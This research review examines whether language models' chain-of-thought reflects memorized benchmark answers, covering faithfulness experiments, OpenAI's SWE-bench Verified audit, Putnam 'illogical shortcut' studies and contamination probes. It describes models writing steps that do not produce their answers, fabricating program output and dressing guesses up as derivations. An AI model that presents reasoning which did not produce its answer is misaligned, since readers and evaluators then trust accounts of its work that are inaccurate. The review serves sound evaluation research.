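So far, it is mostly an assumption that models use a memorized answer the way they use a hint. The circuit studies described above didn't trace any model working back from a memorized answer to an intermediate value. In both of their cases of memory, the recalled answer competed with a result instead of shaping the steps toward it. The closest evidence is from Cox and colleagues, who induced models to invent premises by acting on their activations and not through the prompt, but there the pressure came from the researchers and not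 from a memory. A hint also differs from a memorized answer because a person has said the hinted answer is right. Anthropic's researchers guess that features related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, may have drawn Haiku to the hint, and a memorized answer doesn't come from a user.

The effect of memory is also harder to test than the effect of a hint. According to a LessWrong post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, hint-based evaluations count a question only if the model's answer without the hint differs from the hinted one. Researchers can't make the same comparison for memory, because they can't ask the model the question without its memory. Restoring a few layers to an earlier state, as Yan and colleagues did, is a crude substitute that requires the weights from before and after the training.

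### How many written steps affect the answer

If a model already has the answer before it writes the steps, changing the steps shouldn't change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting a model's chain of thought short and asking for the answer immediately, or by inserting a mistake into the chain. Another LessWrong post, *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, summarizes the result: on many tasks, the models gave their answers without using the chain. It also describes a 2023 experiment by Gao in which GPT models still solved word problems after he changed an intermediate number by up to 3. Those models are obsolete, but newer studies use the same basic technique on models that write much longer chains.

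Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each step separately in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, which they later extended to newer models. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, stopped the chain there, and recorded how much the model's probability for its original answer moved. They repeated this with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too, since those steps alone might have been enough to produce the answer. A step's score is the average size of the two shifts. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or below, which means it moves the probability by at most half a percentage point on average.

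On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's written steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps left most of its accuracy intact, but removing high-scoring steps quickly ruined it.

These percentages don't measure memorization. Changing the line "12 × 80 = 960" to "12 × 80 = 963" won't affect the answer of a model that has memorized 160, can redo the multiplication internally, or has already written 960 twice. The benchmarks in the study are all public and old enough to have leaked, but the score doesn't show which explanation applies to a given step.

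The position of the idle steps can help distinguish a memorized answer from one the model worked out. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the answer after every step and found that it typically jumps from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often within one step and well before the chain ends. Stopping at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports similarly that dropping the last segment of the chain cut token use by 26.8% and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%, while dropping about two thirds of the reasoning lowered it by 8.6%. The models seem to solve the problem partway through and then keep checking. A memorized answer that the question alone can trigger should instead be stable from the start.

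*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested for that and found very little of it. The model was right 1.5% of the time when asked for an answer straight after the question. Among the trials it eventually got right, fewer than 5% had the correct answer after the first step, and accuracy rose gradually as steps were added. The same study found a flaw in many experiments that alter a finished chain. A model given a complete chain tends to copy the answer stated in it instead of following the reasoning again, so a step that mattered when the model wrote it can seem to have no effect when it is altered later. Zhao and colleagues largely avoid this problem by stopping the chain at the altered step, but an earlier step may already have stated the answer.

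The tests that look for a stable answer at the start would all miss a memorized answer that the model recalls only after writing some steps. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suggests in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that written steps may work like words people mumble to jog their memory. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect something similar about long chains. If he is right, the model wouldn't have the answer at the start and would lose it without the text, but changing a few numbers in the text would do no harm. Qwen3-32B loses much of its accuracy without its chain, which is compatible with this explanation and equally with the model having reasoned its way to the answers.

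## Signs of recall in the written steps

Most people who read a model's response have only the text and can't inspect the model's activations or rerun it with altered steps. Recall can still show in the text, because steps that didn't produce the answer may not lead to it. In the AIME response, for example, the fraction's numerator and denominator added up to 60,671, but the answer was 237. Six signs suggest recall, though each can also have another cause.

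### Six signs and their innocent explanations

A number has no source if it isn't in the problem, doesn't follow from earlier lines and isn't a standard fact, such as the 60 minutes in an hour. For example, a model might invent three piles of books to get from 480 to 160. Whole formulas can also appear without a source. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a 2023 Putnam problem that asks how many arrangements of coins on a grid a player can reach by legal moves. The model abruptly counted the paths from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner, which gives the correct answer. The researchers wrote beside it, "Lucky guess? Contamination?" It may be neither, because people often do part of a calculation in their heads, and a strong mathematician might see at once how the coins correspond to paths.

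Every solution leaves something out, so a skipped step is only suspicious if it is a hard part of the problem. A 1963 Putnam problem asks for which whole number a the polynomial x² − x + a divides x¹³ + x + 90. Qwen 72B, an Alibaba model, found the roots of x² − x + 2, made a false claim about them, and wrote that "after testing and verifying" it found that a = 2 works. The answer is correct, but the response doesn't include the test, which is the hard part. But an expert might also skip a step like this because it seems routine. Some developers also hide or summarize a model's thinking, so the step may exist where the reader can't see it.

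On the same problem, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking concluded at line 520 of its working that "there is no integer a" and gave 2 as its final answer on the next line. Another Gemini model also contradicted itself on the 1997 rectangle problem. It calculated that a side was 22 long and immediately concluded that it was 28, which is the correct length but appeared nowhere earlier in the response. The innocent explanation is that the model noticed its mistake and corrected it without writing the correction down.

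Coding benchmarks provide good examples of solutions that use a fact the problem never supplied. One task in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asks for a change to pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests, which the model can't see, import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A model that uses this name may remember the original fix, or it may have picked an obvious name for a function that gets annotations. Sometimes the prompt does supply the fact, but the reader overlooked it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that the bug report or its comments already contained the solution for 32.67% of successful fixes on a related benchmark.

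If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that works out its own answer should disagree with it. Agreeing with a known error is therefore a sign of recall, as when Claude Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 for the area of a triangle. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) applies this to a test of which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. After reviewers correct the official labels, a model that memorized the old ones should keep giving them and lose accuracy on those questions. The study calls this evidence, not proof, and the method can only detect memorization of the published labels. A model can also match a wrong answer by making the same mistake as the question's author. For example, if a car drives somewhere at 60 km/h and returns at 90 km/h, and the official answer gives its average speed as 75, a model that also answers 75 may have just averaged the two speeds.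 A misprint such as 27 for 72 would be much harder to match by accident.

A model may name the source of the problem, for instance by writing that it comes from the 2025 AIME. This suggests that the model has seen the problem, but it may have inferred the exam from the style, since few other exams ask for m + n. It may also name the wrong exam, or identify the right exam without having memorized the answer. Even so, a remark like this is a reason to check the steps.

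Some evidence links these signs to answers a model already has. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls a jump from a broken argument to the correct answer a "miracle step". The experimenters had models answer the same problems without any working and checked whether the correct answer was among their top candidates. This was true for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where the model had reached the correct answer through reasoning that was flawed in some other way. The difference fits memorization, which the paper describes as a likely contributor. But 63% is already high, and easy problems or guessable answers would also produce correct candidates.

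### Checking a solution line by line

Looking for signs while reading is unreliable, because a fluent solution encourages the reader to skim. A slower check has three steps:

1. Recompute every line, assuming the earlier lines are right.
2. Trace each number to the problem, an earlier line or a standard fact, and mark any number that has no origin.
3. Find the last valid line before the first error and finish the problem from there without looking at the rest.

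Take the car again, and suppose the trip is 180 km each way. The official answer for its average speed is 72 km/h. A model writes this solution, made up here for illustration:

1. The outward trip takes 180 / 60 = 3 hours.
2. The return trip takes 180 / 90 = 2 hours.
3. The car covers 360 km in 3 + 2 = 6 hours.
4. This gives 360 / 6 = 60 km/h.
5. The faster return adds 12 km/h, so the average speed is 60 + 12 = 72 km/h.

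Recomputing each line shows one arithmetic error, in line 3, where 3 + 2 should be 5. Tracing each number to its source shows that the 12 in line 5 doesn't come from the problem or any earlier line, but it is the difference between 72 and 60. Continuing correctly from line 2, the last valid line, gives 360 / 5 = 72.

The written steps lead to 60, so they didn't produce the answer of 72, which the model probably had before it wrote line 5. This doesn't mean it had memorized this item, because it could easily have computed 72 from line 2 with one addition and one division, without writing out those steps. It could also have remembered a textbook example, since speeds of 60 and 90 give an average of 72 whatever the distance.

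The amount of work left after the last valid line is therefore useful evidence. In the rectangle problem, Gemini correctly wrote that the side is 2√(r² − 25), where r is the radius of the circle through the triangle's corners. It then used the wrong value for r² but still answered 28. The correct value, 221, does give 2√196 = 28, but finding it takes a further geometric argument about the triangle's third corner, which is more to do silently than one addition. A related Gemini model could also supply a length from this problem that its prompt had left out, so memory explains this 28 better than it explains the 72 in the made-up solution.

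Carrying an error forward to see where it leads can also help reveal recall. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a response to a 2015 Putnam problem in which a model adds up 2 + 4 + 8 + … and gets −2. The sum grows without limit, but the usual formula for a geometric series gives −2 if it is applied where it isn't valid. The response still ends in the correct answer, 17/21, which would be hard to guess, so it looks like a strong case of recall.

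But the bad step can produce that answer. The problem asks for the sum of 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all whole-number triples that can be the sides of a triangle. If the model uses the invalid formula throughout, the total for all triples is −1/4. The triples that fail because a, b or c is too long contribute −4/3, 3/14 and 5/84, and subtracting them gives

−1/4 + 4/3 − 3/14 − 5/84 = 68/84 = 17/21.

The errors in the two invalid sums cancel out. The model should have justified this method, but it may really have reached the answer that way.

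### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 public Python projects. For each task, the model receives a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the fix. Hidden tests check the model's changes. The official answer, called the gold patch, is the fix that a person originally wrote. Because the projects are public, the fixes often end up in training data.

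In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, such as the `get_annotation` function. In another 18.8%, they checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

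GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as nearly impossible because of these faults. One of them comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", noted that the code it was working on was a development version of 4.1, and decided to implement it. OpenAI says that the model correctly placed the parameter in Django 4.1, which slightly overstates how sure the model was.

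GPT-5.2 could have learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark. Which source it learned from makes little difference to the score on this task, because the release notes contain the detail that the tests check. The chain of thought is unusually explicit about where the parameter came from. Someone who saw only the finished code would have found a sensible parameter name and had no reason for suspicion. OpenAI printed the chain of thought for only this one of the 31 tasks, so the others may have different explanations.

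OpenAI then looked for memorization across the whole benchmark. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's description, gold patch and tests, and could change its prompts or write the opening words of the other model's response. A judge model rated how much new information each response revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

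Gemini's example is the most convincing of the three printed. Given only a task ID, Gemini described a bug that let usernames end in a line break, and reproduced the gold patch down to the line numbers. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z` at the end of two search patterns, so that they match only at the very end of the username. It is hard to see how a model could get all this from an ID without having seen the fix.

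GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of the description, which said that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It wrote the same two lines as the gold patch, including a check for a missing password that wasn't in the prompt. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 remembered the lines without their position and put them too early in the function. The original fix has them after the code that looks for the username under another name, so GPT-5.2's version would exit before that lookup and reject some valid logins.

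Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deleted those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix existed, and a model attempting the task would have access to them anyway. The prompt had also explained what the fix was meant to stop. This example shows that Opus had memorized some of Astropy's code, but not that it had seen the fix.

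OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions during training, but it didn't say how many. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) provided a count. Its experimenters gave each model a task ID and a few pieces of the description, and human experts decided when to reveal more. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests.

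The 18% is more informative because the weaker levels of recall include naming the files that the fix changed, which a model that knows a public project well can often do from the bug report. *Cross-Context Verification* cites work by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on the benchmark, but also up to 53% on files outside it.

After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some of those tasks also have hidden tests that enforce requirements missing from the description, so a model that passes them raises the same question as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`.

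### Illogical shortcuts on Putnam problems

Arcuschin and colleagues searched mathematics solutions for a more specific fault, which they call an unfaithful illogical shortcut. The model uses a clearly invalid step to reach the answer, and nothing in its written solution identifies the step as invalid.

The researchers started with 326 Putnam problems and kept 215 whose answers seemed hard to guess, which ruled out yes-or-no questions, for example. They gave these to six models, two from each of three developers, with one model in each pair that thinks at length before responding and one that doesn't. They discarded every response with a wrong answer and had a model pick out the steps that mattered to the argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether it made an obviously invalid deduction and whether a later line took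 it back. The researchers reviewed every response with a step that met all eight criteria.

| Model | Correct responses | Confirmed shortcuts | Share | Share flagged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% | 34.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79 | 3 | 3.8% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, thinking | 172 | 2 | 1.2% | 9.9% |
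| Qwen 72B | 51 | 10 | 19.6% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B, thinking | 115 | 1 | 0.9% | 16.5% |

The thinking model from each developer took fewer shortcuts than its counterpart. The counts are small, and elsewhere the paper lists only 41 correct responses for Qwen 72B, which would raise its share to 24.4%. The last column comes from a rerun with a newer judge, apparently without the manual review. It shows the same pattern at much higher rates. The researchers consider their own rates a lower bound.

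That review matters because models are poor at judging these steps. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked its own solutions in a fresh chat, it flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 solutions with confirmed shortcuts. Arcuschin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model knows when it is being illogical. But it also flagged 40 of its other 56 correct solutions, so the result on the 13 isn't strong evidence for that.

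A shortcut that ends in the right answer may often be a guess rather than a sign of recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also took shortcuts on the 2024 Putnam, which it is unlikely to have memorized because the exam came out after its stated training cutoff. How hard an answer is to guess also depends on how much of the problem the model has already solved. In the 1963 problem, setting x to 0 and then to 1 shows that a must divide both 90 and 92, which leaves only 1, −1, 2 and −2. A 1988 problem asks for the rank of a certain matrix with 2n + 1 rows. Claude's argument for 2n was invalid, but a standard fact about such matrices rules out anything higher, so 2n is the natural guess.

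DeepSeek R1 guessed more openly. On a 2020 problem, it calculated that the answer couldn't be π/4, then wrote that π/4 was likely because this was a competition problem, and submitted that answer, which was correct. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a Llama model that solved exactly one problem from the 2025 AIME, with faulty reasoning, and attributes this to chance. Guesses spread evenly over the thousand possible answers would have given the model only about a 3% chance of getting any of the 30 problems right, but models guess better than that because they can use clues in the question.

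The best evidence for guessing comes from a small rerun by Arcuschin and colleagues, who had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try each of the 13 problems with confirmed shortcuts twice more. It took shortcuts in 17 of the 26 new attempts, and only five of those 17 reached the right answer. Eight of the nine attempts without a shortcut were correct. If the model had memorized the answers and used shortcuts to reach them, the attempts with shortcuts should have been right far more often.

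The original study couldn't show this because it discarded every wrong answer at the start. A model that guesses on many problems will get some right, and only those were left to examine. Memory may still explain some of the five, since a model may recall an answer on one attempt and not on the next.

### Where the signs mislead

Experts leave the same kinds of gaps in their solutions. Arcuschin and colleagues tried an earlier version of their checking method on official Putnam solutions, but found so many typing errors that they had to test it on International Mathematical Olympiad solutions instead. One of these showed that every prime factor of a number is either 7 or leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The author then used the fact that every divisor must leave a remainder of 0 or 1, without writing it out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was doing the checking, missed the inference and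 marked the correct but terse step as invalid. A person who knew less number theory than the author might have made the same mistake.

Gaps in the written steps can also appear when a model computes part of the answer without writing it down. Models may even write no steps, as on some grade-school problems in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), and still have either computed the answer or memorized it. A reader who treats gaps as signs of recall will therefore suspect some models that computed their answers.

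Readers can also make the opposite error, because a recited solution may show none of the six signs. *LogitTrace* (2025) describes a model that received only a few keywords from a problem, yet wrote a full chain of thought and the correct answer. Recall is the likely explanation because the model saw so little of the problem. If the model had been given the complete question, a reader could have checked every line of the same response and found nothing suspicious.

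## Tests that withhold part of the question or the working

A memorized solution can look perfect, so a tester who suspects one has to change the prompt and see what the model still gets right. A probe is a test prompt built to reveal whether a model has already seen an item. Some probes cut off the end of the question, and others forbid the model to write any working, so the model lacks something it would normally need. If it still succeeds, it may have remembered the missing part, but it may also have guessed it or worked it out silently.

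### Finishing a question from its opening words

*Reasoning or Memorization?*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, tested whether models can complete benchmark questions from their opening words. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n must divide 24, which has seven divisors greater than 1. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, then worked through it and got 7. Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, wrote a different question about divisors with five answer options and chose 16.

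The researchers repeated this on six benchmarks while studying why random rewards raise Qwen's scores. They kept the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each question and let the model continue, always taking its most probable next token. They counted how often it restored the missing text exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored the rest exactly for 54.6% of them and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

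The table gives the share of questions each model restored exactly on five of the benchmarks. The 2025 AIME and this version of LiveMathBench came out after the two models.

| Benchmark | Qwen, from 80% | Qwen, from 60% | Qwen, from 40% | Llama, from 80% | Llama, from 60% | Llama, from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
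| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

The argument from these results to memorized answers goes like this:

1. The opening of a question doesn't determine how it ends.
2. The model writes the missing part exactly.
3. So the model saw the question during training.
4. Questions usually leak along with their answers.
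5. So the model can give the answer from memory.

The first premise is sometimes false. Neither model can have seen the 2025 AIME, yet given 80% of the text, Qwen restored five of its 30 questions and Llama restored three. Many AIME questions end with a stock request for m + n, and if the cut falls just before it, a model that knows the exam's style can fill it in. Given 60% of the text, neither model restored any questions. The same happened on LiveMathBench. A tester should therefore cut off more than the last fifth of a question and run the same test on questions the model can't have seen. Compared with these results, 54.6% on MATH-500 is much too high for guesswork.

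Some of the restored text would also be very hard to guess. A 2024 AIME problem asks for the largest possible real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z, where z is a complex number with |z| = 4. Qwen2.5-7B received the question only up to 117i and supplied 96, 144 and 4.

### From a remembered question to a remembered answer

The step from 3 to 5 is weaker. Once a model has restored a question, the whole question is in its context, so the model can solve it like any other. Given "Suppose a and b are different prime numbers greater than", Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored a question about how many divisors a(2a + b) − 2a² + ab has. It simplified the expression to 2ab, a product of three different primes, and multiplied 2 × 2 × 2 to get 8, which is correct. Each step is valid. The model had almost certainly memorized the question, but the response doesn't show that it had memorized the answer.

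Another response is harder to explain without a memorized answer. The task in a 2024 AIME problem is to count the triples of nonnegative whole numbers that satisfy a + b + c = 300 and a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000. Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored both equations and proposed a Python program to search the possible values. It then gave the correct answer, 601, as the program's output, although no program had run and the model had written that output itself.

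The search would have covered 45,451 triples that add up to 300, which is far too many to check silently. The two equations together imply that (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so one of the numbers must be 100, and the other two can share the remaining 200 in 201 ways. Three choices of which number is 100 give 603 triples, but this counts (100, 100, 100) three times, so the answer is 603 − 2 = 601. The printed response doesn't use this shortcut, and the model solved only four of the 30 problems on this exam when it had the full text. The 601 probably came from memory, which would make the program a reconstructed derivation.

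Invented program output isn't always a sign that a model memorized the answer, though. Qwen2.5-7B also ended its solution to the complex-number problem with invented output, 540, but it had already correctly reduced the problem to the square root of 324² + 432². Since 324 and 432 are 3 × 108 and 4 × 108, the root is 5 × 108 = 540, which a model could plausibly compute in one step.

The 2024 AIME scores as a whole also suggest memorization. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of the 30 questions correctly when given the full text, and four each time when given only 80%, 60% or 40% of it, though they may not have been the same four. When given 40%, it restored the missing text of five questions, so the problems it could answer seem to be largely the ones it could recite.

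Llama3.1-8B is a poor comparison for answer accuracy because it scored only 1.6% on complete MATH-500 problems. Its 2.4% on incomplete ones is therefore weak evidence of what a model without memory of the problems could do. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, scored 43.6% on complete problems and 15% when given 60% of the text. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses or come from questions that were nearly complete, and Llama may have memorized a few too, but Qwen's 53.6% is still far higher. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's accuracy from 60% of the text was only 2%, but it solved only 7% of the complete problems, so its accuracy could not have dropped much.

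### When a model fails to finish the question

A model's failure to restore the missing text isn't good evidence that it never saw the questions in training. Qwen3-14B-Base restored 43.6% of MATH-500 questions from 60% of their text, while Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba made from it by further training, restored 7.4%. The further training can't have undone the exposure. It presumably made the model more likely to respond to a partial question instead of continuing it. Most models that people use have had similar training.

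The MinervaMath results are puzzling for a similar reason. Yan and colleagues found signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B recalled answers to some MinervaMath questions, but in this test it restored only one of the 272 questions from 60% of the text. Either Yan and colleagues' rule counted too many questions as leaked, or the model had learned the answers without learning the questions' exact wording.

Rewording is the most serious problem for completion tests. Lan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math the first 40% of GSM8K and MATH questions known to be in its training data, and kept the best of 16 continuations. They scored each continuation's overlap with the real ending from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. The overlap fell from 0.551 to 0.213 on GSM8K and from 0.621 to 0.267 on MATH when they reworded the questions first. The share of questions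 with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts also fell by about half on both. A model that learned its answers from a reworded copy could therefore easily go undetected when a tester uses the original wording.

### Deleted options and added examples

Deng and colleagues devised a version of the test for multiple-choice questions, in which the model guesses a deleted option. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) ran it on 513 MMLU questions and six models. The prompt gives the question and its options with one wrong option hidden, marks the correct one, and asks for the hidden text. A model could find a hidden correct option by solving the problem, but it usually can't deduce which wrong answers the question's author chose. The chance of an exact match by luck is close to zero, but the study's main measure is more lenient and counts any guess that shares at least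 half its tokens with the original.

Some wrong options are predictable, however. For Jack's books, 960 would be an obvious choice because it is the total number of pages in the stack. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compared newly generated questions on machine learning and finance with three published benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed far fewer hidden options on the new questions. They still guessed some because, according to the paper, the options sometimes follow a pattern. Testers therefore need new questions here too, to measure how often guessing works. A model that remembers the options also may not have memorized which one is correct.

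Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, test a whole benchmark by adding text instead of removing it. Their method, CoDeC, compares the probability a model assigns to an item's text on its own with the probability it assigns to the same text after another item from the benchmark. If the benchmark is new to the model, the extra item usually raises the probability by showing the style and format. If the model has memorized the benchmark, the extra item adds little and can disrupt recall, so the probability tends to drop. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which it drops. On models with public training data, datasets from that data scored higher than unseen ones in 99.9% of comparisons. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning.

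According to the CoDeC paper, a high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the benchmark was in the training data. A model fine-tuned on MMLU questions also got high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. Training on similar practice questions could have the same effect. CoDeC can therefore show that a model is suspiciously familiar with a kind of test, but not that it has memorized the answer to any particular question.

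### Forcing an answer without working

A more direct test for memorized answers is to give the model the whole question without letting it write out any working. Lan and colleagues call their version the Zero-CoT (chain-of-thought) Probe. If a model's weights are public, they begin its response with "The final answer is:" and an open answer box, so the model has to continue with the answer. With a closed model such as GPT-4o, they can only instruct it to put the answer in a box and write nothing else.

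The model could still compute the answer silently, so the probe needs a control set. The researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite every question with a new setting and new numbers of about the same size, but the same method of solution. Two other models checked each new question and its answer, and the researchers used it only if both approved. For example, Jack's 6 books become Emily's 5 notebooks, in a stack 15 inches high with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer changes from 160 to 270, so having memorized the original answer doesn't help.

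The researchers compare the original and renumbered questions on four measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of forced answers that are correct.
- **Consistency** is the share that match the answer the model gives when it can write out its working. This doesn't require the official answers.
- **First-token probability** is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the official answer.
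- **All-token probability** is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, this is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

The two probabilities can reveal a memory too weak to change the model's answer, but testers can't get them for many closed models.

The reasoning behind the probe is simpler than for unfinished questions:

1. Without working, the model does better on the original questions than on the renumbered ones.
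2. The two sets are equally hard.
3. Silent computation would help equally with both.
4. So the model has memorized some of the original answers.

### Turning the gap into a confidence score

A gap between the two sets could be due to chance, so Lan and colleagues calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the model had no advantage on the originals. They then convert it into a Bayes factor (BF), which is how many times more probable the result is with contamination than without it, and into a score they call Contamination Confidence (C):

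BF = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

C = BF / (BF + 1)

If p is 0.01, its natural logarithm is −4.605, so the denominator is 2.718 × 0.01 × 4.605 ≈ 0.125. BF is then about 8, and C is 8/9, or about 0.89. The formula applies up to p = 1/e, or about 0.37. For higher values of p, the researchers set BF to 1, which makes C 0.5.

A C of 0.89 means that the probability of contamination is at most 89%, assuming contamination was as likely as not before the test. The formula gives an upper bound on the Bayes factor, so the true value may be well below 8. A tester who thought contamination was 10% likely before the test should put it at no more than 47% after the same result.

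Lan and colleagues also describe C as a measure of how severe the contamination is, but it depends heavily on the number of questions. They tested one deliberately contaminated model on samples of different sizes. With 50 questions, its accuracy was 28% on the originals and 18% on the renumbered versions, and C was only 0.578. With 1,000 questions, the gap was again about 10 points, but C was 1.000. The size of the gap is a better guide to severity. C can't fall below 0.5, so even the lowest score isn't evidence that the model is clean, only a sign that the test found no evidence of contamination.

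### Qwen2.5-Math on questions it had trained on

Qwen's developers say they used GSM8K's training set, which is open to all developers, for Qwen2.5-Math. Lan and colleagues took 500 questions from that set, so they knew the model had seen them. When the model had to answer without writing out its working, it got 45.8% of the original questions and 33.4% of the renumbered versions right. The originals lost this advantage when the model could write out its working, with scores of 95.8% on the originals and 96.2% on the renumbered versions.

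The model also got 42% right without writing out any working when the researchers reworded the original questions but kept the numbers. Most of its advantage therefore remained after a change of wording that would defeat a completion test. This fits the researchers' idea that the model has a shortcut from a question's meaning to its answer.

The model had memorized surprisingly few answers. It had trained on every one of these questions, yet it couldn't answer more than half of them directly. The gap of 12.4 points corresponds to 62 of the 500 questions. The number of memorized answers is probably higher, because the model may also have memorized some that it could compute. If it was equally likely to memorize answers it could compute and answers it couldn't, it had memorized about 19% of all the answers.

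Lan and colleagues conclude that written reasoning masks memorization. Their figures show that a tester couldn't detect these memorized answers from ordinary scores, but not that the model relies on memory when it can write out its working. It solves 96.2% of the renumbered problems, so it can presumably solve most of the originals the same way, without help from memory. The probe also doesn't test whether faulty steps would have changed the answer.

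### Are the renumbered questions harder?

The gap would mean much less if the new numbers made the questions harder. Lan and colleagues cite the nearly equal scores with working as evidence that the new questions are no harder. That isn't enough, because almost every question is easy for this model when it can write out its working. Awkward numbers might matter only when it has to do the whole calculation without writing anything down.

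A better check is to change the numbers in questions that the model has never seen. GSM1K is a set of grade-school problems that came out after Qwen2.5-Math's training data was collected. Without working, the model scored 23.5% on the originals and 22% on the versions with changed numbers. DeepSeek-Math, another open mathematics model, scored 16% and 21.5%. According to the paper, this test used 500 questions, but 23.5% of 500 isn't a whole number. All the percentages would fit a sample of 200, and a gap of a few points could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

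The researchers also contaminated a model themselves. They split Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, into two halves and trained Qwen2.5-Math on six reworded versions of each problem in one half, but never on the original wording. Without working, the model correctly answered 26.1% of the original problems from that half and 17.5% of the renumbered versions. On the other half, it scored 13.8% and 12.3%. This is the strongest evidence for the probe, because both halves were renumbered the same way but the gap was large only where the answers had leaked. It also shows that a model can memorize answers from reworded problems alone.

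Scores on the renumbered questions also differ between the halves, at 17.5% and 12.3%. If the two halves were equally hard before training, the training must also have taught the model something that worked with new numbers. The probe rightly excludes this gain, because a method that works on new numbers isn't a memorized answer. A second model, trained on questions from physics, chemistry, business and finance, had a gap of only one point between its renumbered halves.

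### Test sets and commercial models

Lan and colleagues then ran the probe on the GSM8K test set and MATH-500, where they didn't know whether the questions had leaked. The table compares accuracy without working in these tests and the earlier ones.

| Model | Questions | Original | Renumbered | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K training set | 45.8% | 33.4% | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1K | 23.5% | 22.0% | 0.500 |
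| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM8K test set | 29.7% | 28.1% | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH-500 | 34.0% | 32.4% | 0.520 |
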